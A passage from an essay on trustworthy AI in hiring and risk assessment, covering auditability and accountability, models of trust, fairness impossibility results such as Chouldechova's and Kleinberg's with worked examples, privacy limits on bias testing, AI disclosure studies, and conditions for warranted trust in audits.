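The first step requires more than a system that people can understand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability, the ability to examine a system systematically and independently, from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which makes its workings understandable. Transparency and explainability both help an auditor, but neither is the same as auditability. For example, a vendor might keep its model secret from the public but give an auditor the model, the logs and the training data. That model could be easier to audit than a simple scoring formula that anyone can follow, if the formula's vendor kept no record of which version it ran in March.

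Kun describes how a school district in Houston used software to estimate each teacher's contribution to students' test results, then used the estimates in decisions on dismissals and pay rises. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the estimates. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district stopped using the software about a decade after its introduction. A forum such as a court can therefore act even when a system is not auditable, but these teachers waited years for a remedy.

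Kun's example of accountability done well is Wilson and colleagues' 2020 audit of software from pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for other firms. Before delivering each model, pymetrics tested it with the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of harm. If a tool selects half of the men who apply, for instance, it should select at least 40 per cent of the women. The auditors checked whether pymetrics had implemented this test correctly, whether it had used demographic data to train its models, and whether an error or an attacker could produce an unfair model. They concluded that the company had passed, subject to stated limitations.

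Kun compares the audit with his own model of accountability and finds that the audit skipped one stage, the debate between the forum and the company. The only sanction was publication of the results, and pymetrics had 30 days to deal with any bad findings before they became public. Publication counts as a consequence on Bovens's account, because a vendor can lose customers over a bad report. But it is a weak consequence and works only if employers read the report and care about the result. The audit also measured pymetrics against the company's own fairness commitments, which an applicant might have considered too modest.

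### How each link can fail

The simplest failure occurs when a tool is auditable but nobody audits it. Keeping records might still improve the vendor's conduct if it expects an audit one day. If it doesn't, the records may have no effect, and the recruiter knows no more than before about whether the tool works.

An audit can also produce a clear finding that nobody acts on. Suppose an auditor reports that an employer's hiring tool selects women at 60 per cent of the rate for men. The employer files the report away, the regulator never requests it, and the rejected women don't know it exists. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to outcomes such as a redesigned product or a change in policy.

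A law may not create an effective forum for accountability. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, and it can fine those that don't (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). So the law has an actor, a standard and possible penalties, but the city has done a poor job of identifying employers that break it.

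An employer can be accountable and still unfair. If a regulator's rules cover sex and race but not age, an employer could answer all the regulator's questions and be cleared while its hiring tool marks down older applicants. Even under better rules, employers are usually held to account only after they have discriminated. They may pay compensation, but the applicants have still lost the jobs. Accountability makes unfairness less likely only if employers expect the consequences to cost more than prevention.

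People can also distrust a fair system or trust an unfair one. Singh and Mayer explain this in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* with a model in which people judge whether a party is competent (ability), cares about their interests (benevolence) and follows acceptable principles (integrity). In one of their examples, a bank's mortgage software favours married applicants. A married couple who disapprove of this may think the bank has poor principles but cares about their interests. In another, the software favours underrepresented groups to promote diversity, and an applicant from outside those groups may approve of its principles but expect it to work against their interests.

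Singh and Mayer use these cases to separate benevolence from integrity, but the cases also show why trust does not reflect fairness. A person can benefit from an unfair system or be refused a loan by a fair one. In the hiring case, an applicant who reaches the top fifty has little reason to question the ranking, while one who ranks 400th may distrust even a fair tool. Each sees only their own result, which is almost no evidence of how the tool treats groups.

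### Linking technologies to reasons for trust

Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, try to show how specific technologies could affect trust. They start from the same three judgements, which Roger Mayer and two colleagues had proposed in 1995 for trust within organisations, and add predictability from later work by Dietz and Den Hartog. They then sort the technologies into four classes:

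- fair technologies, which detect or prevent discrimination
- explainable technologies, which help people understand results
- auditable technologies, which let third parties supervise or challenge a model
- safe technologies, which keep a system working as intended when someone attacks it

Toreini and colleagues link these classes of technology to ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability through an intermediate step. They borrow it from Siau and colleagues, who distinguished three sets of qualities that affect trust in technology. Humane qualities concern the person, such as their personality, culture and willingness to take risks. Environmental qualities concern the task and the institutions around the technology. Technological qualities concern performance, purpose and process. Toreini and colleagues rate how important each set is for each class of technology.

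They give reasons for some of these connections. Accuracy and speed show a model's ability, but if nobody can see how it works, people can judge its benevolence and integrity only through the company that develops or uses it. This is a good argument, and it fits the hiring tool. An applicant can't tell from a score whether the vendor cares about applicants, but she might learn something from how it handles complaints. They also argue that fairness improvements affect trust only when people can see them. A vendor that removes a bias against older applicants has made its product more trustworthy, but applicants have no new reason to trust it until they see better results, a news report or published statistics.

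The ratings have much less support. Toreini and colleagues say they based them on their own understanding, and they cite no experiment or survey that tests them. They briefly explain the ratings for fairness, explainability and safety, but not those for auditability, where they rank technological qualities below humane and environmental ones. That ranking is odd because their description of technological qualities includes being able to answer questions about how a system reached a result, which is much of what an auditor wants to know. They also say that assessing how input data influence a model's output "ensures predictability". This might help an auditor predict how the tool will treat the next batch of applications, but it can't ensure that the vendor won't change the model.

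In a more modest attempt, Singh and Mayer draw up a grid that crosses ability, benevolence and integrity with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and write questions for each of the twelve cells. Under ability and accountability, for example, they ask whether the system assembles the data needed to justify its decisions to regulators, which is close to asking whether it is auditable. The grid gives examiners questions to ask, but it does not show that good answers will produce trust.

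Toreini and colleagues' description of degrees of trust raises a further problem. Following Dietz and Den Hartog, they list "deterrence-based trust", in which someone is willing to act because rules constrain the other party so tightly that there seems to be no risk. Dietz and Den Hartog consider this a form of distrust. If they are right, the better a law constrains the vendor, the less the recruiter's willingness to use the tool depends on trusting the vendor.

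The objection is strongest where enforcement is perfect, which is rare. An employer that buys an audited tool still accepts the risk that the auditor missed something or that the vendor will cheat later. The employer can therefore trust the vendor, in the sense of accepting vulnerability, even if its confidence comes partly from the threat of a fine. It also trusts the auditor and the regulator, whose work it can't check.

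### What researchers mean when they promise trust

In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) studied how researchers connect fairness, accountability and transparency with trust. They began with 78 texts, mostly academic, selected by a Partnership on AI working group of 30 people from industry and universities. Knowles and colleagues read the texts for answers to five questions and found three broad answers to each.

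| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Users, who knowingly work with the system; subjects, whom it affects; controllers, who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it |
| What do they trust? | The technology; the organisation behind it; structures such as laws and oversight |
| On what basis? | Understanding; social relations; feelings |
| With what aim? | To gain trust; to maintain it; to restore it |
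| Why does trust matter? | It helps people make good decisions; it serves other ends, such as adoption; it is valuable in itself |

Choosing one answer to each question gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, possible meanings of "trust in AI". These are combinations the categories allow, not separate theories that Knowles and colleagues found. This range of meanings explains how two papers can both claim to increase trust and have almost nothing in common. One might help a recruiter recognise scores she shouldn't rely on, while the other reassures the public that regulators can punish employers.

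The literature mostly describes three patterns. In the first, transparency helps users make better decisions because they understand the technology well enough to know when to follow it. In the second, organisations pay visible attention to fairness so that the people they affect will accept AI. In the third, accountability limits harm, and laws and oversight help people feel safe in a society that uses AI widely. A single hiring tool could involve all three. The recruiter needs to know when a score is unreliable, the employer wants applicants to accept the process, and the public wants someone to stop employers that misuse the tool.

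The second pattern is the most open to abuse. An employer that values fairness because it increases acceptance has a reason to stop improving the tool once applicants are satisfied, even if it is still unfair. The employer may also choose a fairness measure that makes the tool look good over one that detects a problem.

Knowles and colleagues then applied the same questions to 57 papers from the FAccT conference that mentioned trust, about a quarter of its proceedings from 2018 to 2021. The papers on transparency and fairness mostly fitted the expected patterns. However, 10 of the 23 fairness papers dealt with trust in the technology itself. Knowles and colleagues find this strange when the people trusting the technology are those it affects. For example, job applicants can rarely examine a hiring tool and may not know that an employer used one.

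The papers on accountability fitted worst. They said surprisingly little about regulators' trust, laws or oversight, and more about trust in organisations. This was the smallest group, so Knowles and colleagues treat the result as a question for further research. It is still strange for a paper to recommend accountability as a route to trust without discussing the forum, meaning those who can judge the organisation.

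Knowles and colleagues found that some papers presented these qualities as a way to promote distrust, or warned that they could produce unwarranted trust. One warned that efforts to make a dataset more representative can give a system authority, "merited or not". Others warned that audits based on statistical measures of fairness could have the same effect and discourage people from looking at deeper inequality. Several papers aimed to help people recognise when not to trust a system. Overall, the researchers found that this literature considered distrust the most suitable attitude to AI at the time, because developers had not dealt adequately with its potential harms.

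If an audit shows that a hiring tool ranks older applicants unfairly, the audit succeeds when the recruiter trusts the tool less. An audit programme fails if it raises trust in good and bad tools alike.

Distrust can also make auditing harder. One FAccT paper that Knowles and colleagues discuss found that public distrust of organisations contributes to tighter controls on demographic data, which make it harder to check for discrimination. An applicant who suspects that an employer will use her ethnicity against her may not disclose it, and without it an auditor can't easily tell whether her suspicion is justified.

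Few of the papers define trust, so Knowles and colleagues often had to infer what the writers meant when coding them, and other readers might have sorted some papers differently. The working group also added texts to fill gaps it had noticed, so the first collection does not show how common each view is. More importantly, the study describes what researchers assume about trust but does not test whether fairness makes anyone accept a hiring tool.

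### Accountability as a requirement or as a frame

Researchers also disagree about whether accountability is one quality among several or covers all the others. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines auditability and accountability as one of six dimensions, alongside safety, fairness, explainability, privacy and environmental well-being. On this view, a third party should be able to assess a system, and it should be clear who is responsible when it fails.

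Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) give accountability a larger role in *Trustworthy AI*, a different survey with the same short title. They think it applies throughout a system's lifecycle and obliges those involved to justify the system's design, implementation and operation as consistent with human values. They therefore treat accountability as a "comprehensive justification" of every other requirement, and auditability follows from it because others must be able to review that justification. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes a cryptographic way to audit AI without revealing confidential information, adopts this view as a reason to focus on accountability.

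Li and colleagues' view explains how accountability relates to the other qualities, which a list of separate qualities does not. An employer has to answer for whether its tool is fair, private and robust, not for accountability as an additional quality. It has to answer for these at several stages, since the vendor may have chosen poor training data, or the employer may have used a sound model for the wrong job.

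But Li and colleagues also propose to judge accountability by how far people can evaluate the other requirements and their effects, which leaves out half of Bovens's definition. Suppose the employer tests its hiring tool for accuracy, fairness and privacy at every stage, documents the results and invites an auditor to review them. The employer would do well on this measure even if no court, regulator or customer could make it change anything. Bovens would say that the employer has prepared a thorough account but is not yet accountable to anyone.

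## When do the parts of trustworthy AI conflict?

If accountability means justifying every other quality, an employer must be able to justify its choice when it cannot have two of those qualities at once. Some of these conflicts are mathematical, and engineers cannot remove them. For example, two reasonable tests of fairness can contradict each other when two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. Other conflicts come from decisions about who may hold personal data or what a company must publish, and better design or a change in the law can ease them.

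### Why fairness measures can exclude one another

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of the Black and white defendants who received it reoffended. Both had described the data correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose label means the same for both in this sense must have unequal error rates.

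Her proof uses four quantities, measured separately in each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

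One equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from counting people. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 80 per cent means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The total number of wrong flags is therefore Np × (1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by N(1−p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

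If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only part of the equation that can differ between them is p/(1−p), which rises with the base rate. The group that reoffends more often must then have a higher false positive rate. Here is the calculation for two groups with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
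| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (one for every four above) | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

People who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though a flag is equally accurate in both groups.

The developer can make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. If the tool wrongly flags 160 people in group B instead of 40, both rates are 20 per cent, but only half the people it flags in group B reoffend. If the developer instead cuts the rate in group A to 5 per cent and keeps PPV at 80 per cent, the tool can flag only 25 non-reoffenders and 100 reoffenders there, so it misses 400 of the 500 who reoffend.

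Chouldechova tested COMPAS on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova still found a substantial imbalance at the higher "high risk" cut-off preferred by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 20,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, where the gap did not close at any cut-off.

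Unequal error rates matter because labels affect how people are treated. Suppose a court gives 24 months to everyone labelled high risk and 12 months to everyone else. At the rates in the table, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 14.4 months in group A and 12.6 months in group B.

### The same conflict in scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for these tools, starting from three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders.

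A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Call the average score of reoffenders x and that of non-reoffenders y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1−p)y. This gives y = 1−x for a group with a base rate of 50 per cent and y = (1−x)/4 for a group with a base rate of 20 per cent. The two groups can have the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

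The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to scores that people assign. A recruiter who estimated each applicant's chance of success herself would face the same conflict as a software program.

A vendor can't avoid the problem by supplying calibrated scores and leaving the decision to the employer. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that applying one cut-off to perfectly calibrated scores generally produces decisions that are more accurate for one group than for another. It gives a method for finding the most accurate decisions that avoid this difference, and a version that also keeps the groups' error rates as close as possible. But the method requires each person's group as an input, and it sometimes decides borderline cases by lottery. An employer that used applicants' ethnicity in this way could easily break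 discrimination law.

Equal selection rates, which some employment rules favour, also conflict with the other measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three common notions of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. In the example above, if both groups had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the tool would flag 500 people in group A and 320 in group B.

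### What the proofs leave open

All the measures can be equal across the groups at once if the groups have equal base rates. If base rates differ, a tool that never makes a mistake has equal error rates and an equal PPV in both groups, but not equal selection rates. In the example above, it would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. A tool that makes yes-or-no decisions can also have equal error rates and an equal PPV if every flag is correct, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups, and it misses the same share of positives in each. This rarely helps much, because a tool usually has to flag very few people to avoid all false positives.

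The proofs also concern exact equality, which few employers would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated what happens if the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV may each differ slightly between groups. They found that many combinations of values satisfy all three measures to within five percentage points when base rates differ by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness is possible only if base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect, but had not worked out how close base rates need to be in practice.

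Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real datasets covering education, employment, loans and health. For each, they checked whether a tool could select a list of people that met all three relaxed conditions without reducing its PPV. In data on employment in New York, where the base rates for four racial groups were between 42 and 50 per cent, they found such lists at every size. In data on diabetes risk, where the base rate was 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, they found them only at sizes of 5 to 10 per cent of patients. They found none for the results of a Ukrainian-language exam. The base rates there were close, at 11 per cent for boys and 4 per cent for girls, but small gaps are apparently harder to handle when the outcome is rare.

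These results are optimistic because Bell and colleagues chose the lists knowing everyone's actual outcome. They showed that a fair selection existed, but a vendor would still have to build a model that could find it in advance. They cite better evidence from Rodolfa and colleagues, who made false negative rates more equal in four public-policy problems with a negligible loss of PPV. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also cites tests on 18 datasets in which many models were approximately fair by several measures. So the theorem rules out perfection, but the trade-off required to come close varies a great deal and has to be measured for each tool.

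Another way to resolve the conflict is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where people respond to how an institution will classify them, as taxpayers do when they expect an inspection. In their model, the institution first makes error rates equal by randomising some decisions, then adjusts fines or rewards until both groups comply equally often. Both measures of fairness can then hold. But this moves the unequal treatment from the decisions to their consequences, because two people who receive the same decision may face different penalties if they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty point out that some institutions already accept this, for example by scaling fines to income. The approach doesn't help where people can't change the outcome, as with an inherited disease.

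Base rates may also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, which depends on policing as well as behaviour. If officers patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, that group will appear to reoffend more often. A tool could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the group's risk of reoffending.

However, correcting the data can create a false impression of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they used data from audit studies. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's apparent ethnicity.

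### Choosing between the measures

Since mathematics can't determine which fairness measure to use, someone has to decide which errors matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the choice depends on how the system is used. In medical screening, where a positive result leads to a second test, a missed case is usually the worse error, so equal false negative rates may matter most. In detention decisions, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibrated scores.

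In hiring, a false negative is a good applicant whom the tool ranks too low, so applicants have most reason to care about the false negative rate. The employer can't calculate this rate from its own records, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) discusses this problem, known as selective labelling, and the practice of preselecting some candidates at random. An employer that hired a few low-ranked applicants at random could estimate how many good ones the tool misses, but many employers would consider that expensive.

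*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the arithmetic used to compare groups involves a choice. If a tool selects 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the difference is only one percentage point, but men are twice as likely to be selected. An employer with these results will look much fairer if it reports the difference rather than the ratio.

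*Measuring the right thing* (2025) proposes choosing a measure by its effect on something people care about, such as their long-term financial position. This gives the employer a defensible reason for its choice, though people may still disagree about which effects count. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool that passes a statistical test can still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it.

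Some critics think choosing between statistics is too narrow a task. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, treats choosing what a metric covers as political and says such metrics fail to account for structural injustice. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) recommends first asking what social inequalities lie behind the different base rates and whether an algorithm is a suitable response. A court might conclude, for example, that it should detain fewer people before trial. Doing so would make the tool's errors less harmful, but the mathematical conflict would remain and the errors would still be unequal.

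A company cannot avoid the argument by testing every measure it can think of, because Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness. Whenever the two groups' data differ at all, a tool that passes every item will fail some further criterion, even when base rates are equal. The proof's definition of failure is very broad, though. It would include male applicants living slightly further from the office than female ones, even if this had no effect on anyone's ranking. The theorem therefore does not show that every tool is unfair in a way that matters. Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria can steadily reduce the largest difference that remains undetected.

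### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

An employer that wants to compare how its tool ranks applicants from different ethnic groups needs to know their ethnicity, which many would rather keep private. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other matters, but not to data on sex or age. The employer can therefore test for bias against women or older people more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority or people with disabilities.

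The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers extended this exception in a 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A new Article 4a also covers other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use them as well as those that develop them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the exception applies only to biases that could harm health and safety or adversely affect fundamental rights.

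*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a provider may use such data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The provider must also limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a narrow scope and robust safeguards in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

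The article removes a legal obstacle but does not require applicants to answer questions about their ethnicity or health. The requirement to delete data also means that an employer that has fixed a bias may need to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

Distrust can make this conflict worse. Knowles and colleagues note that people affected by AI may restrict access to their personal data because they feel they have little power over the companies that use it. This can start a loop:

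1. Applicants distrust an employer and withhold their ethnicity.
2. An auditor has too little data to check whether the tool treats ethnic groups fairly.
3. Any bias stays hidden, and an employer with a fair tool can't prove that it is fair.
4. Applicants have no new reason to trust the employer, so they continue to withhold their data.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. If the tool treated everyone alike, two or three of them would reach the top fifty on average, and the chance that none did would be only about 8 per cent. If 60 of them withhold their ethnicity, the auditor can identify only 40. The chance of finding none of those 40 in the top fifty is then more than a third, even with a fair tool, so finding none would be weak evidence of bias. The 40 may also be unrepresentative, since people who have experienced discrimination may be the least willing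 to state their ethnicity.

Knowles and colleagues draw the steps from different papers, so the loop as a whole is an inference. The loop is also not inevitable. For example, applicants might give the information to an independent body that they trust more than the employer, and that body could report only overall results. Institutions can therefore reduce the conflict between privacy and bias testing, which makes it different from the conflict between fairness measures, but they can't make the data risk-free.

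### Openness, security and trade secrets

Publishing a tool's details helps outsiders find its faults, but it can also help people exploit them. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which someone alters an input to mislead a model, and others in which someone extracts knowledge about the model to design such inputs. An applicant who knew exactly how a hiring tool worked might add hidden text to her CV to raise her score. Explanations can also reveal personal data, for instance if an employer explains a rejection by comparing the applicant with someone it hired.

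Penn and Patty cite work by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod showing that transparency can benefit the decision-maker, rather than invite cheating, when the actions that raise a score also improve the outcome. For example, applicants who learn that a hiring tool rewards a welding certificate may train as welders, while applicants who learn that it rewards the word "motivated" will add the word to their applications.

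Trade secrets create a different conflict, because the vendor wants to protect its income. Secrecy may encourage it to invest in a better tool, but it also prevents rejected applicants from contesting their scores. In both cases, giving an auditor confidential access reveals less to attackers and competitors than publishing everything, but applicants then have to rely on the auditor's word.

Technical qualities can conflict in similar ways. Li and colleagues report that training a model to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that making a model fairer can reduce accuracy and robustness for some groups. But they also cite research in which models that resisted small changes to their inputs performed better on new data. Whether two qualities conflict therefore depends on the method and the data. They conclude that developers should optimise the qualities together,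 since improving each one separately may not improve the whole system.

### Disclosure that lowers trust

Openness can also conflict with trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to read short news articles that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In two later sessions, some participants saw a one-line statement that AI had been used. Others saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure, leaving 34.

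| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Checks of an article's source, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The detailed statement lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. The one-line statement did not lower trust in either, yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version. The overall fall in subscriptions from 50 to 28 per cent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or boredom may also explain part of the difference between reading with and without disclosures.

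In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann studied trust in people who say they have used AI. Disclosure lowered trust in an experiment where participants judged a described situation, and a second experiment confirmed the pattern. Participants saw the person's way of working as less typical, and then saw the person as less committed and less authentic. In Schilke and Reimann's example, a manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and her colleagues may think she has avoided making the judgement herself. They warn that such reactions could encourage people to hide their use of AI, since those who comply with a disclosure rule lose trust and those who don't comply avoid that loss.

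A fall in trust after disclosure can be sensible if AI use makes an article less reliable. Prajod and colleagues had used AI for every article, so readers who saw no disclosure were trusting the articles without knowing how they were made. But the questionnaire scores hardly differed between articles that AI had lightly edited and those it had largely written, so readers do not seem to have adjusted their trust to how much AI had contributed. A company that judges disclosure only by whether trust rises will tend to publish the vaguest statement it can. It would learn more by checking whether people can tell good work from bad after reading the disclosure.

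### What an umbrella term does to these conflicts

Reinhardt's objection that "trustworthy" hides which principles a developer applied also holds for these choices. One vendor might equalise false negative rates, another might equalise PPV, and a third might never test for ethnic bias, yet all three could call their products fair and trustworthy. Reporting a single measure also hides what the vendor gave up to achieve it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* avoids this by reporting two fairness measures in each of eight domains, along with the loss of accuracy where available.

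The term "trustworthy AI" can also expose conflicts, because it puts the competing demands on one list. A vendor that has promised trustworthiness, not just fairness, has to deal with privacy too. The European guidelines call for methodical handling of conflicts between their requirements. For the hiring tool, that could mean a short record stating which fairness measure the vendor chose, how the tool performs on the others, what data the vendor declined to collect, and who approved these decisions and why. This record would give a rejected applicant or a court a specific decision to challenge, although it would not make the choices right, and a vendor could write it afterward to justify whatever was cheapest.

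## What would an audit have to do to make trust well founded?

A vendor that writes its own record can use it to justify whatever choice was cheapest, so recruiters and applicants have reason to want someone else to examine the hiring tool. An outside audit may make people trust the tool more, but good advertising may do the same. Trust is well founded only if people trust the tool because it deserves their trust, and would stop trusting it if it didn't.

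### Trust in a specific commitment

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a definition. It starts from a "contract", a specific commitment, stated or implied, about what a system will do. A hiring tool might have one contract to predict who will do warehouse work well and another to ignore applicants' ages. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. The idea of a contract comes partly from Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, but here the obligation falls on the developer, which avoids the objection that software can't promise anything.

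A contract can be limited to certain kinds of case. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance, but is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another. Users who learn which is which can sensibly trust it on the first kind. An audit could therefore give people good reason to trust a mediocre tool for some jobs.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system's ability to keep the contract changed. Their example is a polished interface. Developers with large budgets can afford both good models and good interfaces, so the two often go together. But a recruiter who trusts a tool because of its elegant screens would trust it just as much if an engineer ruined its predictions, so her trust is unwarranted even if the tool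 is excellent. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

Like the polished interface, an audit report could be a sign of quality even if the audit detected nothing. Companies that can afford good engineers can also afford auditors, so audited tools might be better on average.

Researchers have no agreed name for this kind of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on what "appropriate trust" means, and lists related terms including "warranted", "justified" and "calibrated" trust. "Calibrated" comes from research on automation, where Lee and Moray (1994) described calibration as a correspondence between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust can correspond to what a machine can do without being caused by it. A recruiter who is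 80 per cent confident in all software matches a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, but she will be just as confident after it breaks.

### Correct trust that depends on luck

A philosophical example from Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* shows where the causal definition needs care. Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr Fell, who he knows has always been trustworthy. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. The coin lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi's trust was sensible, but Fell did what he hoped only by luck.

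Whether Pazzi's trust passes Jacovi and colleagues' test depends on which fact we imagine changing. Pazzi would not have trusted Fell if Fell had been unreliable for years, so his trust does respond to Fell's general character. But he would still have trusted Fell if the coin had landed the other way.

Trust based on an audit can also be right by luck. Suppose an auditor competently tests version 1 of a hiring tool and passes it. The vendor then switches to version 2, which nobody has tested but which works equally well. A recruiter who relies on the report is right about the tool, but she would have been just as confident in a broken version 2. Her trust looks warranted if the contract is about "the vendor's hiring tool", because a bad version 1 would have failed the audit, but it is unwarranted if the contract is about the version she is using now. The second answer seems better, and Jacovi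 and colleagues allow for it by treating the context of use as part of the contract.

Carter's own remedy is "apt" trust, which succeeds because the person is good at judging whom to trust. He adds a higher grade for people who also know the limits of their judgement. His example of someone who doesn't is Mr X, who overrates his own charm. Mr X entrusts some information to Mrs Y, who keeps it to herself, but he would as readily have given her secrets that she could have sold for a fortune. Carter is writing about trust between people, but a recruiter can make the same mistake with an audit. She may rely on it for the warehouse jobs it covered and be just as ready to rely on it for hiring surgeons, which it did not cover.

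The causal test should also measure how much trust responds to the faults that matter, because trust in an audited tool nearly always responds to some possible change in quality. Almost any audit, for example, would fail a tool that gave every applicant a blank score.

### Four conditions

For an audit to connect people's trust to a tool's quality, information has to travel from the tool to the auditor's result, from the result to the report, from the report to the tool in use, and from there to people's attitudes. It can get lost at any of these points, which gives four conditions:

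1. The audit's result depends on how good the system is.
2. The auditor reports the result truthfully.
3. The finding covers the use and the time for which people rely on it.
4. People's trust responds to the finding.

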